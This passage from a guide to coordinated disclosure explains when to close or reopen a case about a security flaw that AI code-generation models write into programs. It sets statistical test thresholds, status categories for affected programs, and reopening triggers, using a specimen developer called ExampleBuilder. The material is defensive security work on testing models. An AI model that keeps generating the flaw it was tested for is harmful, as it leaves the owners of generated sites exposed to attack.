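A real advisory would also have a contact address, credit for the researcher and a section for each of the other models. The progress entry matters more here than in an ordinary advisory, because readers might otherwise take publication to mean that the repair is finished. The coordinator should update the entry when the numbers change.

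### When to close the case

The case needs to stay open after publication so that someone can answer the owners who write in. But if the coordinator waits for every owner to repair the flaw, the case will never close. The coordinator can reasonably close it when four conditions hold.

1. Each platform and model developer has either passed the agreed test or stated in writing what it won't change. A pass might mean that the upper limit on the recurrence rate is below 5%, which takes 73 working programs without a failure. In the specimen, 2 failures out of 50 leave an upper limit of about 13%, so ExampleBuilder has more to do.
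2. The advisory is public, with the test, the repair and temporary protection, and the CVE records agree with it.
3. Every confirmed program has a final status: repaired and retested, withdrawn, protected by its host, refused by its owner, or unanswered after a reminder and the final notice.
4. A named organisation has agreed to keep the advisory online, answer questions and repeat the test on new versions.

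The third condition needs careful definitions. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a finding as acknowledged once the maintainer responds, and as patched once a patch lands in the project after the report. These categories suit open-source libraries, but a generated site also needs one for repairs that are live. The public totals should also keep "unanswered" separate from "repaired", or the case will look more successful than it was.

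A disputed record needn't keep the case open if the dispute is only about who is responsible and the advisory states both positions. If the dispute is about whether the flaw exists, the coordinator should have someone else repeat the test before closing the case.

The coordinator should reopen the case if attackers begin exploiting the flaw, another widely used model is found to write it, or a repaired model starts writing it again. For a repaired model, a fair trigger is a new test in which the lower confidence limit for the failure rate is above the agreed 5%. Six failures in fifty working programs are enough to meet that condition.
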